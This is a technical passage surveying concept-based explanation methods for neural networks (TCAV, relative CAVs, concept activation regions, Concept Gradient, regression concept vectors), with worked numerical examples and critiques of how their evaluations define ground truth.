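They tested ConceptSHAP rather than the TCAV score, using concept directions built the way TCAV builds them. ConceptSHAP credits each concept with its average contribution when added to every possible combination of the others. They scored each method by the share of concept pairs it put in the right order, so a random ranking would get 0.5 on average. ConceptSHAP got 0.44 for workplace violence, 0.33 for diagnosing diseases and 0.45 for screening job applicants. The best method looks up similar texts from the same dataset in which the concept already has its new value. On the same three models, it averaged 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85.

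ConceptSHAP does poorly here, but part of the gap may come from how the right answer is defined. The measured effect of gender includes its effect through the nurse's department, because the department in the text changes along with gender. A direction for gender inside the network does not include the causal model's link between gender and department. An explanation could therefore describe the network's response to gender alone correctly and still get the ranking wrong.

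*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) avoids this problem by testing rankings inside the network. It automatically splits the activations of image classifiers into component concepts, rebuilds them with only the top-ranked concepts or with those concepts left out, and records how the logit changes. A better ranking makes the logit change faster. Ranking concepts by Sobol importance, the share of the output's variation that comes from varying each concept, changed the logit faster than ranking them by TCAV score. This is expected, because the TCAV score ignores the size of each sensitivity. The concepts came from the decomposition rather than from a user's examples, but the TCAV score's weakness in ranking should apply to both.

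Aslam and colleagues (2026) compared the TCAV score itself with an expected answer in the necktie experiment. In their collection of celebrity photographs, 99.35% of the people with blond hair wear no necktie, so they expected a network to treat neckties as a sign of "not blond". With difference-of-means CAVs, the average score was 1.000 at all 15 layers they examined across three networks. With SVM CAVs, it was at least 0.87 at 12 layers, but at the other three it was between 0.45 and 0.53 and not significant.

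The expected answer in the necktie test comes from a correlation in the data, from which Aslam and colleagues inferred that the networks might use neckties. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, checked their networks by adding the signal to pictures. The necktie test also has no irrelevant concept for comparison, so a method that gave every concept a score of 1 would have passed it perfectly.

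## Relative concepts, correlated concepts and the choice of comparison examples

In the restaurant-review test, the "food" CAV contrasted reviews that mention food with reviews that don't. Every CAV depends on a contrast like this, so changing the comparison set changes the concept, even if the concept examples stay the same.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, with mean activations of (3, 1) for striped photographs, (3, 0) for dotted ones and (1, 1) for random ones. The difference of means between striped and random photographs is (2, 0), which may represent having any pattern. The difference between striped and dotted photographs is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first.

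Changing the source of comparison examples is a different problem from sampling noise. The CAV approached a limit as Wenkmann and Garreau added random examples from the same source, but a new source changes that limit.

In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call the usual choice of comparison examples "rather arbitrary" and show how much it could matter in the worst case. They picked a sign for each of three classes in an image classifier, then searched for a CAV that pushed the classes' sensitivities away from those signs. The search shifted the TCAV scores, but it worked directly on activations, so it doesn't show that real photographs could produce the same CAV.

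### Relative CAVs

Kim and colleagues noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give CAVs that are far from orthogonal. Both sets of photographs show hair, so a CAV trained against random images reflects hair as well as colour. For finer distinctions they proposed the relative CAV, which comes from a classifier trained to separate concept $C$ from concept $D$ instead of from random images, so that whatever the two sets share largely cancels out.

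A relative CAV for one of three textures compares it with the other two pooled together, for example stripes with dots and mesh. Many of the 2018 results came from relative CAVs, including those for zebras and for the signs of diabetic retinopathy. The high "striped" score for zebras is therefore relative to other textures.

For difference-of-means CAVs at their original length, a relative CAV is the difference between two ordinary ones:

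$$v_{C,D}=\mu_C-\mu_D=(\mu_C-\mu_r)-(\mu_D-\mu_r).$$

The sensitivities subtract in the same way, so $S_{C,D}=S_C-S_D$. A positive value means that $C$ raises the logit more than $D$ does, or lowers it less. With the two-number layer above, three different gradients give these sensitivities:

| Gradient | Striped against random | Dotted against random | Striped against dotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
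| (−0.5, 1) | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

In the second row, stripes lower the logit, but the relative sensitivity is positive because dots lower it more. If every picture of a class had that gradient, the relative TCAV score for "striped" would be 1.

If three texture sets are the same size and each is compared with the other two pooled, the three difference-of-means CAVs add up to zero, and so do the sensitivities for any picture. At least one sensitivity must then be positive unless all three are zero. If none is exactly zero for any picture, the three TCAV scores add up to between 1 and 2, even for a class that has nothing to do with texture. The same is true of ridge regression fitted to all three sets, but not necessarily of other classifiers. The highest score may therefore not mean much in a test like the one Kim and colleagues ran on cucumbers with "lacelike", "honeycombed"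 and "bumpy".

An analyst can avoid most of these misreadings by also computing each concept's score against random images. A relative CAV has no random set to redraw, so the analyst has to resample the concept sets to measure its noise.

### When a CAV responds to a second concept

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if it also separates examples of that concept from examples without it. Formally, the CAV $v_{c_1}$ is entangled with concept $c_2$ if

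$$a^+\cdot v_{c_1}>a^-\cdot v_{c_1}$$

for every activation $a^+$ from images with $c_2$ and every activation $a^-$ from images without it. Real activations overlap too much for such a strict condition, so in practice they compare the distributions of these dot products, or the cosine similarity between the two CAVs.

To study entanglement with known answers, they built Elements, a synthetic dataset whose images each contain four coloured shapes. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. A class is a combination such as "striped triangles", and an image belongs to it if any of its four shapes fits. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions:

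- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be blue or green.
- In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

The "red" and "triangle" CAVs had no positive similarity in the first version and a slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two "red" CAVs trained with different random images.

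The CAVs for mutually exclusive colours had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that the network has encoded that a red shape can't be blue, so the "red" CAV also means "not blue" and "not green". But the comparison set could produce much of this effect by itself. If the random images contain three colours equally often and their mean activation is the average of the three colour means, the three difference-of-means CAVs add up to zero. If the CAVs also have equal lengths and equal angles between them, each pair has a cosine similarity of −1/2. With six colours, it would be −1/5. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with six colours, and suspected that the number of concepts in the group was the reason.

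Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for "striped triangles", a class whose label doesn't depend on colour. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high too. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, so they think it is unlikely to use red and attribute the high score to the entangled CAV.

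They are probably right about the CAV, but the accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle. Red could still add to the logit, because every red striped shape in this version is a triangle, so using that shortcut would not lower accuracy. Testing the network on an image of a red striped square, which the training data never included, would help to show whether it uses red.

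Concepts that often appear together in photographs can also have similar CAVs. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that the CAVs for beards and neckties point in similar directions in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Both attributes appear mostly on men. Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAV for "sidewalk" in ImageNet resembled the one for "hedge". Many of the hedge photographs showed a hedge beside a path or road.

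CAVs handle one concept at a time, so they can't separate what a concept contributes by itself from what it shares with other concepts. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), this is why a concept that the network never used can still come out as important.

### A melanoma classifier and the meaning of "absent"

Nicolson and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network they had trained to recognise melanoma in skin photographs. They took the concepts from a dataset in which experts had labelled clinical features, and used 70 images per concept. For example, the experts labelled vascular structures (visible blood vessels) as regular, irregular or absent.

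With random skin images as the comparison set, the CAVs for medical concepts reached an accuracy of only 50 to 65% on held-out images, where guessing gives 50%. Switching to comparison images labelled "absent" for the feature in question raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. CAVs for simple things, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90%.

The TCAV scores looked sensible with either comparison set. Irregular and atypical features scored high for the malignant class, as doctors would expect, and for many concepts the scores were consistent across layers. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the network judges moles much as a dermatologist does.

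With "absent" comparison images, the CAVs for opposite concepts often had the highest cosine similarity, which gave a reason for doubt. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or less with every other concept's CAV. The pattern disappeared with random comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the two opposites shared a comparison set.

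A little algebra shows how that could happen with difference-of-means CAVs. Let $m$ be the average change in activation when vessels of either kind are present, and let $d$ be half the difference between regular and irregular vessels. Then

$$v_{\text{regular}}=m+d,\qquad v_{\text{irregular}}=m-d,$$

and the dot product of the two is $\lVert m\rVert^2-\lVert d\rVert^2$. It is positive whenever the presence of vessels changes the activation more than their regularity does. Both CAVs then partly mean "has visible vessels", whatever their names.

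Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, because the CAVs with random comparisons barely detected their concepts and those with "absent" comparisons apparently represented something else. The judgement on the "absent" comparisons may be slightly too harsh. If the two CAVs are equally long, a similarity of 0.11 makes $m$ only about 12% longer than $d$, so regularity could still account for a good part of each direction, although some of $d$ will be sampling noise. A relative CAV for irregular against regular vessels would cancel $m$, and its accuracy on held-out images would show whether the network distinguishes the two.

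### The same concept from two image collections

The concept examples matter as much as the comparison examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They did this once with each of two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, as the probe dataset, which supplies both the concept and the comparison examples.

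For 32 concepts common enough to test, the CAVs separated the examples well in both collections. But the two CAVs for the same concept, one from each collection, had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the similarity is low because the collections differ a lot in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

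Other kinds of explanation also changed with the probe images. A weighted list of concepts explained the class "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" when the images came from ADE20k, but by "plaything" and "road" when they came from Pascal. The researchers recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training data.

The study shows that good accuracy doesn't guarantee that an analyst has found *the* direction for a concept. But a similarity below 0.1 doesn't show that the two CAVs represent entirely different things. CAVs from classifiers are noisy in high dimensions, so two CAVs trained on separate halves of ADE20k might also be far apart. Comparing those two halves' CAVs would show how much of the gap comes from the change of dataset. The study also compared the CAVs' directions rather than their TCAV scores, and two quite different directions can still give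 sensitivities with the same sign.

### Constructing the comparison examples

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) tried to make CAVs depend less on which random examples the analyst draws. They measured how well a CAV retrieved pictures that should contain the concept, such as sharks for "fins". Over 50 random draws, the share of cat pictures that a "tail" CAV retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%.

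Their first change borrows from adversarial attacks. They alter each input slightly in the direction that raises the score of its predicted class, which pushes the concept and comparison activations further apart. Their second change takes each comparison activation and subtracts the part that lies in the space spanned by the concept activations, so that what remains is orthogonal to all of them. They also average the weights of ten classifiers. These are the retrieval rates for the VGG16 network, with standard deviations over the 50 draws:

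| Concept | Ordinary CAV | Adversarial CAV | Adversarial and orthogonal CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 18% ± 11 | 77% ± 3 | 80% ± 3 |
| Cat's tail | 52% ± 21 | 81% ± 6 | 67% ± 13 |
| Cat's fur | 43% ± 11 | 56% ± 4 | 51% ± 7 |

The new CAVs are clearly more stable, but a higher retrieval rate doesn't mean they represent the concept better. A CAV for "shark" or "open sea" would retrieve sharks at least as well as one for "fins". If the network classifies the fin pictures as sharks, the adversarial step moves their activations towards a higher shark logit, and the CAV may pick up part of that movement. The TCAV score of "fins" for sharks would then be high partly because of how the analyst made the CAV.

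The orthogonal step also changes the contrast between the concept and comparison examples. After the subtraction, the comparison activations may not correspond to any possible image, and they lack everything they had in common with the concept images. The CAV can then include features that almost all images share.

### Should correlated concepts have orthogonal directions?

Soni and colleagues made comparison activations orthogonal to a concept. Erogullari and colleagues instead make the CAVs of different concepts orthogonal to one another. They fit all the CAVs together and minimise

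$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term is the usual loss for fitting pattern CAVs. In the second, each row of $C$ is one CAV scaled to length 1, so $CC^\top$ contains all their cosine similarities. The term sums the squared differences between $CC^\top$ and the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of orthogonal directions relative to a good fit.

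On CelebA, moderate values of $\alpha$ made the 40 CAVs almost perfectly orthogonal and, on average, slightly improved how well they separated their concepts. Very large values ruined the separation. The effect on separation varied between concepts. In one run, "pale skin" gained the most, "black hair" hardly changed and "young" lost the most.

The benefits were clearest for steering, changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In an image generator, the ordinary "necktie" CAV added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonal CAV added the necktie and changed the rest much less. Erogullari and colleagues also added a timestamp to 40% of the blond training pictures and 0.5% of the others, and often put a white box in the timestamped pictures. Removing the timestamp direction with the ordinary CAV made the network much less accurate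 on clean pictures, but with the orthogonal CAV the network did well on both clean and timestamped pictures.

Overlapping concept directions are harder to handle for TCAV scores, because an analyst wants to know how the network responds to a concept, and two directions may overlap for good reasons. Suppose the CAV for "beard" is (1, 0), the CAV for "necktie" is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of a class logit is (1, −0.5). The sensitivity to "necktie" is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If we remove the component along "beard" from the "necktie" CAV and normalize the result, the new direction is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is −0.5.

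Which sign is right depends on where the overlap came from. If the necktie photographs contained more beards, and a necktie by itself moves the activation along (0, 1), then orthogonalising has removed an error. But if putting a necktie on anyone moves the activation along (0.6, 0.8), the original 0.2 was correct. The new value then measures how the logit would change if the necktie appeared and something else cancelled its effect along the "beard" direction. The two CAVs look the same in both cases, but the analyst could tell the cases apart by measuring the change in activation between pictures that differ only in the necktie.

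The result also depends on the list of concepts. When the method adjusts all the CAVs together, adding a 41st attribute can change the direction for "necktie" and perhaps its score.

Concepts with orthogonal directions can still be statistically dependent. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that orthogonality and independence differ even for a linear model. Suppose a layer has two activations with a correlation of 0.8. The output copies the first activation, and the concept is the second. The output's weights are orthogonal to the concept's direction, yet the output is usually high when the concept is.

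Teneggi and Sulam instead distinguish whether the prediction depends on a concept at all from whether it still does once the other concepts are known. In their example, "stick" may be informative about the prediction "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. Both are legitimate questions about statistical dependence, but orthogonalising CAVs does not answer either of them.

For a TCAV score, choosing better examples is therefore a safer remedy than using orthogonal directions. Delzer and Bender advise taking all the examples from one class, which would help with the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues, for instance. An analyst could compare red with green among the horizontal bars alone, so that orientation wouldn't affect the CAV. This only works if the data contain enough green horizontal bars, the rarer combination.

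### Checks on what a CAV represents

A table of cosine similarities between all the CAVs in a study is a quick first check. Nicolson and colleagues train several CAVs per concept and average the similarities over pairs that used different random sets. This precaution is important because, in high dimensions, two difference-of-means CAVs made from pure noise have a similarity of about 0.5 if they share a comparison set of the same size as the concept sets. This happens because half of each CAV's variance comes from the shared examples.

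A similarity near zero between two CAVs could just mean that both are noisy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. In a layer with 2,048 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. The similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept gives a baseline for comparison. If two "red" CAVs have a similarity of only 0.3, then a similarity of 0.25 between "red" and "triangle" is high.

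Opposed concepts are useful because the analyst knows roughly what to expect. The CAVs for regular and irregular vessels should be less similar to each other than to the CAVs for unrelated features. If they aren't, they probably represent what the two concepts have in common. The analyst can also project images of one concept onto the CAV of another, which tests entanglement more directly than measuring the angle between the two CAVs.

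The last check is to repeat the test with other comparison sets. For "striped" and zebras, these could be random photographs, other textures, and pictures of horses and other animals without stripes. If the score stays high against all of them, it doesn't depend on one particular comparison set. If it changes, the analyst should report the comparison along with the score, for example "striped rather than dotted".

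## Concepts with curved boundaries or graded values

A CAV represents a concept as a single direction in a layer's activation space. For the concept of stripes, this works only if adding stripes to an image shifts its activation in roughly the same direction, whatever else the image shows. If the network doesn't encode the concept this way, a CAV will represent it poorly even when trained on better examples.

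### When no line separates the sets

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. Pictures with horizontal stripes have activations near (2, 0), pictures with vertical stripes near (−2, 0), and plain pictures near (0, 0). If the concept set includes both kinds of stripes, its mean is about (0, 0), the same as for the plain pictures, so the pattern CAV consists entirely of sampling noise. A linear classifier does little better, because a line can separate only one striped cluster from the plain pictures. With sets of equal size, it classifies at most 75% of the examples correctly.

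The network may still depend heavily on stripes. Let the logit for "deckchair" be $a_1^2$, which is about 4 for either kind of stripes and 0 for plain pictures. Its gradient is (4, 0) at (2, 0) and (−4, 0) at (−2, 0). Even if the CAV were (1, 0), half of the striped deckchairs would have a sensitivity of 4 and the other half −4. The TCAV score would be 0.5, which most analysts would take to mean that stripes don't matter.

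*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives a more realistic version with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. A network that tells these species apart has to separate them in its last hidden layer, but it isn't trained to separate striped animals from the rest. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones, even though a line can separate any two species.

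This failure depends on the layer being narrow. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to $n+1$ tight clusters in any way, provided their centres are affinely independent. A linear classifier can fail to separate four clusters in a plane, but will rarely fail with four clusters in a layer of 2,048 dimensions. Failure is more likely when a concept covers hundreds of clusters.

Low accuracy on held-out examples is a warning sign, but *Probing the Probes* points out that a linear classifier fails both when the layer has no information about the concept and when the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly. Training a nonlinear classifier on the same activations helps to tell the two cases apart.

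*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that linear classifiers can separate concepts in many modern models, but that even high accuracy doesn't guarantee one consistent direction for a concept. For the direction to be consistent, any two inputs that differ only in the concept must have activations that differ along the same line.

Suppose stripes move the activation by (1, 2) in some pictures and by (1, −2) in others. The first coordinate alone may be enough to detect stripes, and the average movement is (1, 0). If a logit has gradient (0.5, 1), its sensitivity along that average is 0.5 for every picture, but stripes actually change the logit by about 2.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other. A more flexible classifier can't fix this, because the flat boundary already separates pictures with stripes from those without.

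### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region (CAR), a part of activation space where the concept is mostly present. The region can have a curved boundary and consist of several separate pieces. They assume only that nearby activations in a well-populated part of the space usually come from examples that either all contain the concept or all lack it.

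The construction starts with a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. Their usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$\kappa(a,a')=e^{-\gamma^2\lVert a-a'\rVert^2},$$

which equals 1 when the activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. The concept density at a point $a$ is its average closeness to the concept examples $c_i$ minus its average closeness to the comparison examples $r_j$:

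$$\rho(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a,c_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\kappa(a,r_j).$$

In the deckchair example, treat each cluster as a single point and set $\gamma=1$. The density is about 0.48 at (2, 0) and at (−2, 0), and about −0.98 at (0, 0). It changes sign where the first coordinate is about 1.17 or −1.17, so the area of positive density has two pieces, one for each kind of stripe.

The analyst could use that area as the region, but every check would involve all the examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead train a support vector classifier with the same kernel. It places $a$ in the region if

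$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,t_i\,\kappa(a,a_i)+b>0,$$

where $t_i$ is the label (+1 or −1) of training example $a_i$, and training sets the offset $b$ and the weights $\alpha_i\ge0$. Only the support vectors have weights above zero, so the classifier can ignore the other examples. The class score, which they call the TCAR score, is then

$$\text{TCAR score}=\frac{\text{number of inputs in }X_k\text{ with activations in the region}}{\text{number of inputs in }X_k}.$$

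The density can also show which input features matter for the concept. The analyst applies any feature-importance method to $\rho(f_l(x))$ instead of the class score. The classifier's yes-or-no output wouldn't work for methods that need gradients. Some methods produce importance scores that add up to the class score minus a fixed baseline, and this property also holds when they are applied to the density. On handwritten digits, the importance maps for "loop" and "curvature" had a correlation of 0.71, which makes sense because the same strokes produce both.

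Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the activation space doesn't change any of these results if the kernel depends only on distance. A rotation preserves distances, so the density and the trained classifier give every input the same value as before. The same holds for shifts and reflections.

A CAR's invariance to rotation is a limited advantage over a pattern CAV, because a rotation turns the gradient and the pattern CAV together, so their dot product also stays the same. Rescaling one coordinate of the layer's activations leaves the sensitivity along an unnormalized pattern CAV unchanged too, but it can change a CAR's results, because stretching one axis changes which activations are close together.

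### What the TCAR score measures

The TCAR score doesn't use the part of the network after the chosen layer, so it measures how much a class overlaps with the concept's region, not how the output responds to the concept. In the coloured-bars experiment of Goyal and colleagues, 90% of horizontal bars were red, but recolouring a bar didn't change the network's prediction. The TCAR score of "red" for the horizontal class would still be about 0.9 at any layer where a classifier can detect the colour.

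Crabbé and van der Schaar nevertheless compared the two scores directly. They computed both at the last hidden layer and correlated them, over all pairs of class and concept, with the share of the class's examples that show the concept according to human annotations:

| Data | Size of the last hidden layer | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
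| Heartbeats (ECG) | 32 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs (CUB) | 2,048 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR scores are more faithful than TCAV scores to the true association between classes and concepts. That is right if "association" means how often the two occur together. With a perfect concept classifier, the TCAR score would equal the share of the class's examples annotated with the concept, whether or not the network used the concept. The TCAV score estimates how often moving an example's activations toward the concept would raise the network's score for the class, so a low correlation with the annotated shares isn't an error. For example, the paper counts it against TCAV that it linked American crows with yellow wings, but a high TCAV score doesn't mean that crows have yellow wings.

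Two details of the setup add to the gap. If only a linear layer follows the activations in the heartbeat network, each TCAV score is either 0 or 1 and can't track a share in between. Because there are only two classes, normal and abnormal, this is true whether the slopes are taken of the logit or the probability. In the digit task, the annotations depend only on which digit is shown, so every 2 counts as having a loop, however the writer drew it. Any classifier that recognises the digits will therefore match the annotations.

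Comparing the accuracy of the concept classifiers is fairer, because both methods are then judged on the same task. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained each classifier on 200 concept and 200 comparison examples and tested it on held-out examples. They found that the CAR classifiers were substantially more accurate on all three datasets, especially in the later layers. They attribute this to the number of dimensions, since a linear classifier needs many and later layers tend to have fewer.

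The gap was much smaller in their additional test on birds with ResNet-50. At the last hidden layer, the CAR classifiers reached 89% and the CAV classifiers 87%, each ±1 percentage point. The curved boundary seems to add little in wide layers like this one.

In their medical example, Crabbé and van der Schaar used records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to train a network to predict who would die of it, and took the five grades of the disease as concepts. A linear kernel was enough to detect each grade with 90 to 100% accuracy, so the example didn't need a curved boundary. The regions for higher grades overlapped more with the patients who died, and the researchers concluded that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, and patients with higher grades die more often. The overlap would look similar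 in a network that passed those two scores along without combining them into a grade.

An appendix to the paper describes a version that does measure the response of the output. It uses the slope of the density as a local CAV, which can differ from input to input:

$$S(x)=\nabla\rho(a)\cdot\nabla h_{l,k}(a),\qquad a=f_l(x).$$

With a linear kernel, $\kappa(a,a')=a\cdot a'$, the density is $a\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_r)$ and its slope is $\mu_c-\mu_r$ everywhere, so the local CAV reduces to the unnormalized pattern CAV. The Gaussian kernel gives the right result in the deckchair example, where the slope of the density points away from the plain pictures in both clusters and the sensitivity is about 0.29 at both (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

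However, this local CAV can point away from stronger forms of the concept. At (3, 0), where the stripes are presumably even stronger, the density falls further to the right because the activation is moving away from the cluster of examples. The local CAV therefore points back towards (2, 0), and the sensitivity is about −2.2, even though the logit keeps rising with the strength of the stripes. This happens because the density increases towards typical examples of the concept, which don't always show the concept most strongly.

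### Concept Gradient

A different approach is to predict the strength of the concept and ask how the logit changes as that prediction rises. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, do this with a nonlinear concept predictor $g(a)$. Write $h(a)$ for the class logit. If the activation were a single number, the chain rule would give the answer directly:

$$\frac{dh}{dg}=\frac{h'(a)}{g'(a)}.$$

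With many numbers, many different steps raise $g$ by the same amount, and they can have different effects on $h$. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest one. To first order, the shortest step that raises $g$ by 1 is $\nabla g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$, and it changes the logit by

$$\mathrm{CG}(x)=\frac{\nabla g(a)\cdot\nabla h(a)}{\lVert\nabla g(a)\rVert^2}.$$

In the deckchair example, let $g(a)=a_1^2/4$, which is 1 for both kinds of stripes and 0 for plain pictures. The logit is four times $g$, so the right answer is 4. At (2, 0), $\nabla g$ is (1, 0) and $\nabla h$ is (4, 0), so the formula gives 4. It also gives 4 at (−2, 0), where both gradients change sign, and at (3, 0), where the density method failed. At (0, 0) both gradients are zero and the formula is undefined.

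If $g$ is linear, with $g(a)=w\cdot a+b$, its gradient is $w$ everywhere. Concept Gradient then equals the ordinary conceptual sensitivity along $w/\lVert w\rVert$, divided by $\lVert w\rVert$. Because the division preserves signs, the TCAV score stays the same, but the unit of sensitivity changes from logit per step of length 1 to logit per unit of the concept prediction.

Concept Gradient therefore has the same weakness as filter CAVs. It uses the shortest activation change that raises the detector's output by 1, which may not resemble the change that the concept causes. In the earlier case where contrast affected both numbers in a layer, stripes moved the activation by (1, 0), but the best linear detector of stripes had weights proportional to (1, −0.8). If the weights are exactly (1, −0.8), both (1, 0) and (0.61, −0.49) raise the detector's output by 1, and Concept Gradient uses the second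 because it is shorter. For the logit with gradient (0.5, 1), Concept Gradient's result is −0.18, although stripes would raise the logit by 0.5.

The same formula extends to several concepts at once, using a matrix inverse in place of the division, but the results can look strange. In an example from the paper, the output is $x_0+x_1$ and the two concepts are $x_0$ and $x_0+0.1x_1$. Treated separately, both concepts have a positive effect of about 1, but treated jointly, the first has an effect of −9 and the second 10. The first is negative because raising $x_0$ while keeping the second concept fixed requires a large decrease in $x_1$. Bai and colleagues recommend treating concepts separately, which matched human labels much better in their tests.

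#### How well it worked

To build their concept predictors, Bai and colleagues copied the network under study, retrained the copy's last layers to predict the concepts, and unfroze earlier layers one at a time until the accuracy stopped improving. They went back no further than necessary because earlier layers contain more redundant information, so the concept predictor $g$ might detect the concept from features that the original network ignores when it predicts the class.

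The first test of Concept Gradient used a toy problem in which the concepts were sines of two inputs and the output was a weighted sum of the concepts. The mean squared error in the concepts' estimated effects was 0.0036 with Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 with CAVs. Part of that gap probably comes from the units, because a CAV has length 1 and its sensitivity isn't a rate per unit of the concept. Each sine also rises steadily over the range tested, so the test mostly measures how well each method estimates the size of an effect, which the TCAV score ignores.

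The main test used CUB, a dataset of bird pictures with 200 species and 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. For each picture, it ranked the attributes by importance and measured the share of the bird's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would score about 0.27.

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
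| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The gains are large, but the labels again record which attributes a bird has, not which ones the network uses. Bai and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote, so a concept predictor can get the labels right by recognising the species. Raising its output for "red bill" then means moving towards the species with red bills, which raises their logits even if the network doesn't use bills to classify birds.

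The results also depended on the predictor's architecture and starting weights, so two accurate predictors of the same concept can evidently give quite different explanations. In a version that took gradients at the input pixels, the share for Inception-v3 was 0.87 when the predictor had the same architecture and started from the network's own weights. It fell to about 0.5 with a different architecture. With the same architecture but weights from general ImageNet training, it was 0.58, although that predictor was still 92% accurate, compared with 97% for the one that started from the network's own weights.

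A smaller test used a network that predicted death from the records of 1,700 heart attack patients, with complications as the concepts. A second heart attack and chronic heart failure had the highest values (3.5 and 3.3), and mild complications had values near zero or below, roughly in line with the medical literature. But rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, had a value of 1.6, lower than the 2.3 for atrial fibrillation, which less than doubles the risk of death. The mismatch could come from the network, the data or the method, and the test doesn't show which.

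### Concepts with measured values

Some concepts are quantities, such as the size of cell nuclei in a tissue sample. A pathologist may want to know whether larger nuclei make a "tumour" prediction more likely, and a yes-or-no concept would require an arbitrary cut-off between small and large. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace TCAV's classifier with a linear regression. They measure the quantity in each example, use least squares to fit weights that predict it from the activation, and take those weights as the concept's direction. The sensitivity is the slope of the network's output along that direction.

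They also replaced the TCAV score with a bidirectional score that can be negative. If the sensitivities over the test inputs have mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, then

$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains, so a poorly fitted concept gets a score near zero. Graziani and colleagues then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value among the concepts. Suppose one concept has an $R^2$ of 0.5 and sensitivities with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4, and another has an $R^2$ of 0.8 and sensitivities with mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.3. Their raw scores are 0.25 and −0.8, and dividing both by 0.8 gives final scores of 0.31 and −1.

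They tried this on a network that detects breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue with about 92% accuracy. The concepts were measurements of the nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue. Contrast in the texture pushed the output towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a bidirectional score of 0.25. Texture correlation, which measures how alike neighbouring pixels are, pushed it the other way, with scores of 0.1 and −1. The result for contrast is plausible, because pathologists treat unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign.

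The bidirectional score was most useful for detecting unreliable directions. The regression for the Euler number (the number of objects minus the number of holes) was unstable between runs, so its direction may have been close to random. The significance test on TCAV scores still gave this direction a borderline p-value of 0.01, while the test on bidirectional scores gave 1.0.

A final score of −1 means only that the concept had the largest score in the list by absolute value. Multiplying all the sensitivities by 1,000 wouldn't change the final score, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. $R^2$, like a classifier's accuracy, also needs to be measured on held-out examples.

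Regression weights are also filters, and they tilt in the same way towards whatever suppresses noise. The pattern CAV formula of Pahde and colleagues, $\operatorname{cov}(a,t)/\operatorname{var}(t)$, works unchanged when $t$ is a measured value. Before normalization, the resulting vector is the average change in activation per unit of the measurement.

#### When the values lie on a curve

A single direction assumes that each extra unit moves the activation the same way. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, drops this assumption for graded concepts such as time. Instead of predicting the year $z$ itself, the method looks for a function $f(z)$ that the activations predict well. It minimises

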